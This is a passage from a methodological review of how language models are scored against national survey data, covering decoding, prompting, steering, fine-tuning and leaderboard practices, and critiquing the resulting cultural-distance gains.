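| Number only, greedy | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.165 | 0.082 | Qwen |
| Number only, sampled | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.074 | Mistral |
| Reasoning first, greedy | 0.088 | 0.188 | 0.130 | 0.199 | Llama |
| Reasoning first, sampled | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.062 | Mistral |

Three of the four models come first in at least one row. When the models reasoned first, Mistral's distance fell from 0.188 with greedy decoding to 0.022 with sampling, which means its typical error fell from about 43% of the answer scale's length to about 15%. For comparison, the distance is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians, the largest distance among the six countries compared.

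Part of the advantage of sampling is arithmetical. Suppose a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 60% and the answer 2 a probability of 40%, while the country's average is 3.1. Greedy decoding always yields 4, which is 0.9 away from that average. The sampled answers average 3.2, which is 0.1 away. A score that compares averages is therefore much better with sampling, even though the model is the same.

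However, Libovický found that sampling needed about 100 runs before this distance settled to within 0.005 of its final value, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Even with 100 runs, the gap of 0.003 between Llama and Qwen in the last row is too small to rank them. He recommends reasoning and sampling partly because people usually use chatbots that way. Choosing a set-up for that reason, rather than for its score, does not turn the score into a target. He tested four small models, and newer ones may be less sensitive to decoding, but the arithmetic applies to any model that divides its probability between answers.

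The response scale can matter just as much. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. It chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral middle option, but its answers formed a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale without that option. Khan and colleagues also had five models choose between job applications rewritten to express opposite cultural values. When the models were asked to give reasons before their ratings, their preferences changed strongly on long-term versus short-term orientation but hardly at all on attitudes to hierarchy.

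The choice of topics can also change the result. Khan and colleagues had models answer a questionnaire on six cultural dimensions for each of 65 countries, then grouped the countries by the answers. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping little better than chance. Real national data showed the same pattern, so it is not specific to models. The study did not rank models, but its result gives little reason to expect that the closest model on a few topics will be the closest on others.

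Finally, they tested whether prompts could steer models towards the views of named countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and human populations was 6.14 times the average distance between the human populations. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. By that measure, another country's respondents were still a better substitute for a population than a model told to imitate it. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the models, because a national average tends towards the middle of the scale, while a model run without randomness picks a single option. Still, the model ranked closest to Indonesia can be further from Indonesians than the people of most other countries are.

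Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their method before they see any results. A developer who fixes the wording, the decoding and the scale in advance cannot choose them based on the scores they produce. Those choices may still be poor, so it helps to report results for at least one alternative.

### Leaderboards built on survey data

Public leaderboards give developers a reason to care about small differences in score. The clearest examples that use agreement with survey data are Korean. Lee and colleagues announced a leaderboard for KorNAT, to open in June 2024. Its rankings would depend heavily on the scoring rule. PaLM-2 came first under two of KorNAT's three rules but sixth under the one that rewards "neutral" answers on divided questions. A model that answered "neutral" to every question would score 0.388 under that rule, higher than six of the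 seven models tested.

The other is the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2, which includes KorNAT's social-value questions. Kim and colleagues report that a 10.7-billion-parameter model completed all 4,000 of them in only 188 seconds. But developers there compete for the overall ranking across nine tasks, and there is little evidence that anyone competes specifically for the survey score.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes Value Compass, an online platform from Microsoft Research Asia and several universities that ranks 33 models on 27 dimensions of value. Another model generates and keeps updating the test prompts, and a classifier judges which values the written responses express. Yao, Yi and colleagues reject questionnaires as the basis for the ranking because they think questionnaires measure what a model knows about values, not how it acts. They use survey data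 only in a side comparison, which correlates a model's scores on ten basic values with those of national populations. The platform's operators, not developers, add models to the ranking, so developers have little opportunity to submit many versions and keep the best.

### Selective submission on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers choosing among private results comes from Chatbot Arena, a general leaderboard unrelated to surveys, so it is only an analogy here. Users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish the rating of only one. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google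 tested in the same period.

They could not see the private ratings, so they do not know how much Meta gained. To show that a gain was possible, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these margins are 95% intervals, s is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Under the same assumption, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 22 points too high on average.

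Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are hard to use because they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The winner's curse predicts a gap of the kind they found with identical copies, so that result does not depend on whether they were impartial.

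"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Such rules would be harder to enforce for surveys. Chatbot Arena ratings require votes from the site's users, so outsiders were able to spot Meta's private versions. The World Values Survey is public, so a developer can score 27 versions on its own computers without anyone else knowing. The operators of a leaderboard with private questions, like the Korean one, can count each team's submissions, which also affect how long the hidden questions stay useful, and publish the count next to the score. A reader who knows s and sees that a score is the best of 20 can then calculate how much of the lead luck alone would produce.

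## Judging gains from cultural prompting

Cultural prompting is the easiest way to improve a survey-match score, and it often greatly reduces the cultural distance. The improvement can be evidence of different things, depending on who wrote the prompt, what they were trying to minimise and which answers are used to calculate the distance.

### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues ran an early large test on five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They told each model to answer as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories (for example, "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand"), then asked it the ten map questions. They averaged each model's positions over ten wordings of the instruction, except for GPT-3, which got only one. They then compared the model's distance from each country's surveyed position with its distance when no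 country was named.

| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Countries for which the model came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

With the three newest models, cultural prompting made no difference or did harm for 19% to 29% of countries. The share of countries helped is a poor measure of how much the prompting helped them. It brought GPT-3 closer to the survey values of 80% of countries but reduced its mean distance by only 0.28, while GPT-4o came closer for fewer countries and its mean distance fell by 0.85.

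With cultural prompting, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the results for Switzerland, Andorra and Luxembourg were about as bad. GPT-4o's answers already resembled Finnish ones without the prompt. Naming Finland must have moved its position by at least 2.23 units, the difference between the two distances. The prompt replaced answers that happened to match Finland's with answers based on an inaccurate picture of the country. Losing a close match can't fully explain the worse results, because GPT-4o's distance from Taiwan also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, and it had not been close to Taiwan to begin with.

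Even where the distance falls, naming the country may not be the cause. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports how far DeepSeek-V3.1 is from several countries when prompts name different countries. Its distances are on a much larger scale than the cultural map's, and the figures here are rounded.

| Country in the prompt | Distance from US | From Japan | From Iran | From India | From France |
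|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 252 | 154 | 168 | 153 |
| United States | 98 | 325 | 187 | 233 | 225 |
| Japan | 178 | 98 | 137 | 104 | 109 |
| Iran | 188 | 194 | 126 | 121 | 180 |
| India | 124 | 112 | 78 | 81 | 109 |
| France | 60 | 258 | 159 | 219 | 209 |

The Iran prompt reduced the model's distance from Iran from 154 to 126, but the India prompt reduced it to 78. A country's own prompt gave the shortest distance only for Japan and India. The Japan and India prompts both came closer to France than the France prompt did, and the France prompt came closer to the United States than the US prompt did. Part of the improvement for Iran may therefore come from moving the model away from its default answers, not from knowledge of Iran. These results cover only one model and five countries, but anyone who claims an improvement for Iran can easily run the same check by putting other countries'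 names in the prompt.

### Letting an optimiser write the prompt

Tao and colleagues wrote one instruction and varied a few words of it. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) had software write the instruction, which makes the cultural distance a direct target of optimization. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

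Their manual prompt was "You are a citizen of X", placed before each question. To replace it, a second language model (the proposer) suggests alternative instructions. The model under test answers the ten questions under each candidate instruction for each training country, and the optimiser looks for the instruction θ with the smallest mean distance,

θ* = argmin (1/n) Σ d(c; θ),

where d(c; θ) is the model's distance from country c and the sum runs over the n training countries. The researchers tried two optimisers. COPRO rewrites the best instruction so far, round after round. MIPROv2 searches more widely and uses a statistical model of earlier results to decide what to try next. Each ran once with a small proposer, Llama 3.2 1B, and once with a large one, GPT-OSS 120B.

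Eren and colleagues tested the optimised prompts by dividing the countries into five groups, optimising on four and measuring the distance on the fifth, and repeating this until each group had served as the test. Every distance in the last four rows below therefore comes from a country that was not used to optimise the prompt.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
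|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 2.217 | 2.819 | 3.085 | 2.789 | 3.153 |
| Manual | 0.973 | 2.006 | 2.008 | 1.688 | 1.778 |
| MIPROv2, small proposer | 1.496 | 1.229 | 2.182 | 1.844 | 1.770 |
| MIPROv2, large proposer | 1.350 | 0.818 | 1.499 | 1.369 | 1.364 |
| COPRO, small proposer | 1.206 | 1.295 | 2.400 | 1.700 | 2.015 |
| COPRO, large proposer | 1.021 | 1.163 | 2.250 | 1.695 | 1.860 |

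For GPT-OSS 120B, a manual prompt naming the country reduced the mean distance from 3.153 to 1.778, and the best optimised prompt reduced it to 1.364, so the manual prompt achieved about three quarters of the total reduction. For Llama 3.3 70B, all four optimised prompts (1.021 to 1.496) did worse than the manual one (0.973). Across the table, optimisation beat the manual prompt in only 8 of 20 cases, and one of those gains was 0.008, which is smaller than the 95% margins of error of 0.08 to 0.20.

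Luck can inflate the score of the best of four rows when it is picked after seeing the test results. This probably matters little here, because MIPROv2 with the large proposer did best for four of the five models, mostly by more than the margins of error.

The average also hides large differences between countries. With the same optimiser, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.289 units closer to Jordan but only 0.142 closer to the United States. These figures mix training and test countries, so they show where the model moved but don't measure how well the prompt transfers.

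Eren and colleagues held out countries, but the optimiser worked with the same ten questions and distance formula as the final test. Suppose it found an instruction such as "outside Western Europe, rate God as important and be cautious about trusting strangers" (an invented example). That would help with a held-out country like Ghana without helping on questions about taxes or elections. The results are good evidence that the prompts transfer to new countries, but they don't show whether the prompts transfer to new questions. Testing that would require holding out questions too. A prompt can also change the distance without containing better information about a country, because Nguyen and Ahmad found that tone alone can move a model by up to 2.4 map units.

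Eren and colleagues call their small set of forced-choice questions a proxy for cultural alignment. They acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map does not necessarily imply culturally appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing, long conversations or policy analysis. They tested only in English, and some prompts that improved the average result worsened the results for particular countries.

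### Eight directions the map cannot show

Cultural distance is an easy target because errors in the ten map answers can cancel. If e is the list of errors in a model's ten standardised answers, and W is the map's table of weights, with two rows and ten columns, then the errors move the model's position by We, apart from rescaling. The position is exactly right whenever We = 0. This is two equations in ten unknowns, so the answers can be wrong in eight independent directions without moving the position.

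An invented example with two questions and one coordinate has only one such direction. Both answers are measured in standard deviations from the world average, higher means more traditional, and the coordinate is their mean.

| | Importance of God | National pride | Coordinate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | |
| Model E | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Model F | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

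The country is devout and only mildly patriotic. Model E reverses the two, and each of its answers is wrong by one standard deviation, but the errors cancel, so its distance is zero. Model F is nearly right on both questions but ranks second.

Even the full map could leave out most of a model's error. As a rough calculation, if the model's errors on the ten questions were equally likely to point in any direction, on average a fifth of their total squared size would lie in the two directions that affect its position on the map. Suppose the typical error is one standard deviation per question, so that the total squared error is 10 and the map shows 2 of it. An optimiser that removed only those 2 would reduce the cultural distance to zero, but the typical error per question would fall only from 1 to √0.8, or about 0.89.

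Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. People's values are correlated, which is why two coordinates capture as much as they do, and a prompt that makes a model's answers more religious may well correct its answers on abortion too. Nguyen and Ahmad raise a related worry, that fluctuations in a model's answers could cancel out and make the model look stable on the map. They saw no strong evidence of this in their data, though their design could not rule it out. How often a short distance goes with bad answers has to be measured.

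This is easy to check because anyone who has computed a position already has the ten answers. Publishing the error on each question alongside the distance would make Model E's problem obvious. If an optimised prompt halves the distance but barely changes the average error per question, most of the improvement is in the projection.

### Knowledge of a country and the default profile

When a prompted model matches a country question by question, the match shows knowledge of how people there typically answer, not that the model has adopted their values. Wedgwood and colleagues asked models to predict a country's answers and, separately, to answer as if they were from the country. Prediction brought GPT-5.4 closer to the survey by 0.073, while role-play brought it closer by only 0.031. Prediction also did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.075 against 0.059) and Qwen3-235B (0.034 against 0.020),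 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.019 either way. This suggests that both prompts draw on the same stored knowledge and that asking for a prediction usually brings out more of it.

Models' internal representations show signs of such knowledge. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 43 countries in these representations with the distances between their answers in wave 7 of the WVS. Over the 903 pairs of countries, the rank correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 across models at the layers the study concentrates on. Geographic distance alone correlates with survey distance at 0.25. Among pairs separated by the same geographic distance and in the same part of the world, countries with more similar survey answers still tended to lie closer together in the models. These correlations make it plausible, but don't prove, that country prompts draw on this structure.

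Models predict survey answers better on some subjects than on others, and the map includes religion, one of the subjects they predict best. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, answers about the importance of God were among those that improved most. GPT-5.4's gain from prediction was 0.187 on religion and science, against 0.073 over all questions. Improvements were weak or negative on trust in institutions, fair elections and holding the corrupt to account, which the map's ten questions don't cover. So a large improvement on the map probably overstates how much better a prompted model would do on the whole survey.

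The researchers found the same problem with countries near the default that Tao and colleagues had found with Finland. Asking for a prediction brought GPT-5.4 only 0.010 closer to Great Britain and 0.025 closer to the United States, and it moved Qwen3-235B slightly away from both. The researchers suggest that models handle large, obvious contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions between similar ones. These gains can't be compared in size with those on the map, because the researchers score a single answer against a whole distribution, and that distance can't reach zero where people disagree.

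A cultural prompt also works only when it is present. Without it, a user in Jordan gets a GPT-4o whose distance from Jordan was 4.10 rather than 0.36. Different models have similar defaults. Under neutral prompts, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the half with stronger self-expression values. The five open-weight models studied by Eren and colleagues also cluster on that side. A developer who reports a prompted distance should therefore also report the unprompted one and say whether the product's users get the prompt.

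Cultural prompting usually leaves much of the original gap. For GPT-4o, naming the country in the prompt closed 91% of the gap for Jordan but only 35% of the mean gap across all countries.

### Survey answers in the prompt

A developer can also put some of the country's survey answers in the prompt. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) used 237 WVS questions that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences with two possible answers, such as "important" and "unimportant". Before each test question, the prompt included five other questions completed with the answer most people in the target country gave.

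The first test used Llama 3 8B, in English and with American answers. Without examples, the model missed the majority answer at least once on 117 of the 237 questions. With examples, it gave the majority answer more often on 73% of those 117 questions and less often on 18%. Four other models improved on 51% to 70% of the questions they had missed at least once. The method also worked in other languages with other countries' answers. In Romanian, for instance, Llama 3 improved on 76% of such questions.

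The best method used as examples the five questions that shared the most words and letter sequences with the test question, and random examples did less well. For a statement that immigration increases the risk of terrorism, the prompt already contained American answers on immigration and crime, social conflict, employment, cultural diversity and job vacancies. Getting the terrorism question right then takes little knowledge of the United States. The model's explanation was that the earlier answers took a favourable view of immigration, so this one should too. In rare cases, its explanation was a cruder rule of agreeing if the earlier answers had agreed. The prompt left out the test question itself but included answers to very similar ones, so the improvement reveals little about questions for which no similar answers are available.

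The percentages probably overstate the method's benefit as well. Choenni and Shutova sampled ten answers per question and counted any increase in majority answers as an improvement. A model that gives the majority answer to a question 95% of the time might happen to give it nine times out of ten at first. If the researchers asked again with no examples, it would have about a 60% chance of scoring ten out of ten and counting as improved. The count also left out the 120 questions with perfect first scores, which could only have got worse. Luck cannot explain all of the improvement, since many corrections were large. For Cohere's CommandR, most of the faulty questions had started with almost no majority answers, and it still improved on 65% of them. Running the prompt without examples a second time would show how much of the remaining improvement is noise.

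Choenni and Shutova call their setting somewhat artificial. Users seldom ask a chatbot survey questions, so the method would be useful only if the examples also changed what a model says when values come up indirectly. Choenni and Shutova did not test for that change.

### Steering the model's activations

Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights. It alters the numbers that the model computes internally, its activations, while it processes a text. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, applied it to the map's two axes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated short dilemmas based on the ten map questions, each with one option for either end of an axis, and the researchers selected 600 of them by hand. One asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.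 For half of the dilemmas they recorded the activations h⁺ with the option from one end and h⁻ with the option from the other, and averaged the differences into a steering vector v. During the test they added a multiple of it to the activations:

h′ = h + αv.

The vector contains no information about any country, but its strength α does, because the researchers chose α separately for each model and country to minimise the distance between the model and that country on the map. They chose α using training dilemmas and tested on new ones, but the new dilemmas covered the same ten subjects.

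The experiments covered three small models and four countries, and the results varied widely. The table gives distances for three of the twelve combinations of model and country. "Basic prompt" names the country, "profile" adds a description of a typical inhabitant, and "profile and steering" combines that description with the steering vector.

| Model and country | Default | Basic prompt | Profile | Profile and steering |
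|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Mexico | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Denmark | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 1.63 |

The profile includes Vietnam's average answers to all ten map questions, and the researchers chose α to shorten the distance to Vietnam. The resulting distance of 0.30 therefore shows that they could move Qwen's answers to a chosen point, but it reveals very little about the information Qwen already had on Vietnam. The same distance would be impressive for an untuned model.

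Some profiles also seem to contain mistakes. They describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy", but large majorities in both countries normally tell surveys that they are happy, so the scale was probably reversed. Qwen's distance from Mexico still fell from 3.81 to 0.59 when the profile and steering were combined, so evidently the distance can be short even when the description of the country is wrong.

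Steering is also imprecise. When Dang and colleagues steered models along one axis alone, the models moved along the other by 72% to 81% as much on average. The axes are also correlated among humans (0.47 across countries), so some of this movement may reflect how values go together. Still, a developer making a model's answers more secular will probably change its answers on trust and self-expression as well.

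The intervention lowered accuracy on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% by default to 53.6% with profile and steering. The profile alone lowered it to 56.2%, so steering accounts for the smaller part of the loss. Qwen fell from 73.4% to 70.0% and Llama from 58.5% to 57.5%.

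## Judging gains from fine-tuning on survey answers

Survey fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers behind every answer, whereas a steering vector works only while it is added to the activations. Fine-tuning can have a large effect on the score. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, it raised one model's average similarity to national populations from 0.613 to 0.823. Some of that gain may come from knowledge of particular countries, and the rest may come from learning how people anywhere tend to answer or learning not to put nearly all the probability on one option.

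### From option letters to a loss

The prompt about Andorrans' interest in politics lists four options labelled A to D and stops where the letter of the answer should come. The model computes a score z for every possible next word. Cao and colleagues keep only the scores of the four letters and turn them into probabilities:

p_model(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

In the survey, 15.16% of Andorrans were very interested, 29.02% somewhat, 28.31% not very and 27.51% not at all. The loss for this example is the KL divergence between these shares and the model's probabilities, which is zero when the two match. Training reduces the loss over many such examples. To save computing power, the researchers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA.

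The training data cover 46 countries and 150 questions on subjects such as trust, corruption and migration. For testing, the researchers kept back 61 questions about politics, eight African countries, and 11 countries with a medium GDP, including Thailand, Greece and Peru.

Suppose an untuned model gives "somewhat interested" a probability of 91% and each other option 3%. Its loss is 1.16 (using natural logarithms). An even guess of 25% for each option contains no information about Andorra, but its loss is only 0.03. A model could therefore get almost all of the possible improvement on this question by spreading out its probability.

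Cao and colleagues also tried training directly on the Jensen-Shannon measure that they use for testing. On the political questions in medium-GDP countries, this gave a similarity of 0.763, lower than the 0.784 from training with the KL loss, a close substitute for the test measure.

### Naming the wrong country

The researchers' test with a randomly chosen country in the prompt makes it possible to divide the gain. The prompt might ask about Peru, for example, while the comparison was still with the answers of Thais. The share of the gain that survives this change is

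(tuned, wrong country − untuned) / (tuned, right country − untuned).

For Llama 3 8B Instruct on the political questions, the ratio is (0.764 − 0.584) / (0.784 − 0.584), or 90%. The table gives the similarities for the medium-GDP countries, none of which were in the training data.

| Model and questions | Untuned | Tuned, wrong country | Tuned, right country | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
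| Instruct, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 | 90% |
| Instruct, trained questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 76% |
| Base, new questions | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0% |
| Base, trained questions | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.877 | 58% |

Naming the right country improved the Instruct model's results by 0.057 on questions it had trained on but by only 0.020 on new questions about politics. Most of what the model had learned about differences between countries evidently did not carry over to politics.

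The zero for the base model is unreliable because it is a share of a total gain of only 0.011. On Wasserstein distance, the share is 77%. The two measures agree much better for the Instruct model, where the shares are 95% and 78% on Wasserstein distance and 90% and 76% on the other measure.

Cao and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same control, that tuning makes models more sensitive to which country is named. This is true. Averaged over their seven models and all the tests, naming the wrong country lowers the similarity by 0.026 after tuning and by 0.005 before. (Their text gives the drops as 16.7% and 3.7%, which do not match their published scores.) But the added information about countries accounts for only a small part of the gain, so a developer who claims that training taught a model about Thailand should cite a figure around 0.020 rather than 0.200.

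The control can make the surviving share too high or too low. If the random replacement for Thailand is Vietnam, the wrong name may still carry useful information, which would make the share too high. If the replacement is very unlike Thailand, it may make the answers less accurate than a prompt with no country would, which would make the share too low. A stricter test would train a second copy of the model on data with the country names shuffled. The copy would see the same questions and answers but could learn nothing about particular countries, so the gap between the two models would measure the country knowledge that came from training.

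The tuned Instruct model was also sensitive to the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, its average similarity fell by 0.041, slightly more than the 0.037 it lost when they named the wrong country. The drop is small compared with the overall gain, as the researchers note, but it suggests that the model partly learned where in a list the popular answers tend to be.

### What the base model could already do

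On the new questions, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.770 before tuning and 0.781 after, while the Instruct version went from 0.584 to 0.784. The Instruct version gained about 18 times as much, but the two final scores were nearly the same.

The most likely explanation is that instruction tuning had taught the model to give one confident answer, and survey fine-tuning undid this. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. It used the same loss on American surveys and measured Wasserstein distance, on which an even guess scored 0.178. The base version of Llama 2 7B started at 0.173 and the chat version at 0.308, because the chat version put a high probability on a single letter, such as "A". After tuning, they scored 0.106 and 0.109 respectively. An even guess would have taken the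 chat version from 0.308 to 0.178, so about 65% of its improvement required no knowledge of anyone's opinions.

All seven models that Cao and colleagues tuned show a similar pattern. The figures are averages over the test's five combinations of countries and questions.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned, wrong country | Tuned, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 |
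| Llama 3 8B base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 |

Every tuned model scored between 0.786 and 0.796 when the prompt named the wrong country, regardless of its score before tuning. The gain therefore depends mainly on how badly the model did beforehand, and a developer can report a larger gain by starting from a worse model. The final score is more informative, especially when compared with the score of the untuned base model.

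Restored spread can't be the whole explanation, though. Flattening a model's probabilities evenly doesn't change which option is most likely, but tuning did. On questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, the Instruct model's most likely option matched the most common answer in medium-GDP countries 44.6% of the time before tuning and 56.8% afterwards.

A developer could measure the effect of spread with little compute by dividing all the scores z by one constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 flattens the distribution. The developer would choose the constant on the training questions, then test the untuned model again with it to see what flattening alone achieves. Because a single number can't hold information about 65 countries, only gains beyond those from flattening could reflect anything the model learned about them.

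### The missing average

The country swap does not show whether the task needs a language model. For a question in the training data, a simple way to predict Greece's answer is to average the answers from the 46 training countries, which can be done in a spreadsheet. If the tuned model does no better than this average, it has added no information specific to Greece.

Cao and colleagues report a baseline of this kind in an appendix, but its scores are hard to believe. On the trained questions in medium-GDP countries, they report a score of 0.518 for the pooled average, lower than all seven untuned models and far below the 0.833 that the tuned Llama 3 Instruct reached with the wrong country. For new questions they instead used a "uniform random" distribution, which scored 0.368, but an even guess on the Andorran question would score about 0.9 by the Jensen-Shannon formula. The calculation may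 contain a mistake, and there is still no usable comparison with the pooled average.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) discusses simulations of individual people that predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own earlier answers were at predicting what they said two weeks later. The right baseline for this result is unclear, because guessing the most common answers would already do much better than chance.

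For new questions, the training data contain no average to use. A judge can instead average the other countries' answers to the test question itself. This is a harsh standard for prediction, since the model never saw those answers. It is the right one for a claim about country knowledge, because the average includes everything about the question except what is peculiar to the country. The result is easiest to read as a skill score:

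skill = (model's similarity − average's similarity) / (1 − average's similarity).

A skill of 0 means the model does no better than the pooled average, and 1 means a perfect match. If the average scored 0.85 on the trained questions (an invented figure), the Instruct model's 0.890 would be a skill of 0.27. If the average scored 0.90, the skill would be −0.10, and the pooled average would be the better choice.

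Fine-tuned models may have only modest skill at predicting how answers differ between countries. Cao and colleagues found that the answers of all their models, tuned or not, varied less from country to country than people's real answers do. A model that mostly reproduces a worldwide average would show the same pattern.

### Gains on American surveys

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP to predict the answers of groups within the United States, such as Republicans, Hindus or people in the South. They trained on 22 groups' answers to 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel. They tested on about 500 OpinionQA questions from other rounds of the same panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey.

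On OpinionQA, the mean Wasserstein distance of four base models fell from 0.138–0.173 with the best prompt to 0.094–0.106 after tuning. Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32% to 46%, but the averages in their main table give at most 40%. A fresh sample of the same respondents would have a distance of about 0.031, so even the best tuned model's distance was about three times what would be expected from sampling error alone.

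They did run a version of the swap control. They named one group in the prompt, compared the model's answers with those of another group, and repeated this for every pair. Among people, disagreement grows with the difference in education. The tuned Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern, even though its training data included only two of the six education groups, while the untuned model didn't. This is good evidence that the tuned model uses the group's name. But the researchers present the results as heatmaps and don't calculate how much of the gain remains when the prompt names the wrong group.

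In Suh and colleagues' other results, tuning closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the model and the sampling limit for each of the 22 groups, and about 43% on average for groups missing from the training data. They take this as a sign that the method generalises well. However, a general improvement unrelated to any particular group would also help all of them by similar amounts, and these results do not rule one out.

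One of their comparisons shows how much the score depends on the spread of answers. They trained Llama 2 7B on the same questions with only each group's most common answer as the target. Its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than the untuned model's 0.173, while training on the full distributions brought it to 0.106. The model trained on the most common answers may have learned much about which answers are popular, but its distance stayed high because it put too much probability on those answers.

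### Gains on social science experiments

SocSci210 is a larger collection, with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. Participants read something, such as a headline about young people's savings, and then answer a question about it. The model gets a description of each participant and predicts that person's answer. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40. They report improvements over the "base model", meaning the model before their own training, but both starting models were already instruction-tuned.

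Fine-tuning reduced Qwen 2.5 14B's Wasserstein distance on the 40 new studies by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151. The untuned model was no better than a guess that spread answers evenly across the options, which scored 0.203. Asking the untuned model to reason before it answered reduced the distance to 0.166, achieving 72% of the gain from fine-tuning.

Meanwhile, accuracy for individual participants fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Kolluri and colleagues explain that this measure favours safe guesses, because a prediction near the middle of the scale is never very far off, while a model that reproduces the real variety of answers will often be wrong about a particular person. This trade-off is acceptable for estimating a group's answers, but the result is poor evidence that the model understands individuals better.

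The paper reports no test in which the model gets another participant's description. The closest is a second training method aimed at telling people apart, in which the model learns to prefer a participant's real answer over the answer that someone with a different profile gave to the same question. Individual accuracy rose to 74.0%, but the distance fell only to 0.181, less than half the reduction that ordinary training produced.

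Kolluri and colleagues report a much larger improvement, of 71%, when the model had trained on some versions of an experiment and had to predict the answers in others. Llama 3 8B's distance fell from 0.219 to 0.063, below the 0.090 expected from resampling the study's own participants. The training data contained the same outcome questions, answered by people who had read a slightly different text. If most experimental texts change people's answers only a little, repeating the average answer from the other versions might do nearly as well. The researchers compare their model with a uniform guess (0.180) but not with this rule.

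### Training on text without survey answers

A model's match with a survey can also improve after training unrelated to surveys. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, trained the small multilingual model mT5 on a few thousand sentences from the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. Before and after this training, they had the model complete statements based on 237 WVS questions in 13 languages and correlated the results with survey answers from four countries.

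After the model was trained on the Quran, its answers in Tagalog correlated better with survey answers from all four countries, by 0.26 for Pakistan, 0.15 for Serbia, 0.14 for Germany and 0.11 for Vietnam. Its answers in Bengali correlated less well with all four. All the correlations remained low. An improvement that brings answers in a Philippine language closer to those of both Germany and Pakistan is unlikely to reflect knowledge of either country. Choenni and colleagues traced the changes to individual training sentences and concluded that the meaning of the text might not be the main cause.

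These models are much smaller and older than current chatbots, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the design suggests a useful control. A developer could train a second copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text and subtract its gain from the survey-tuned model's gain.

### Giving every model the same training

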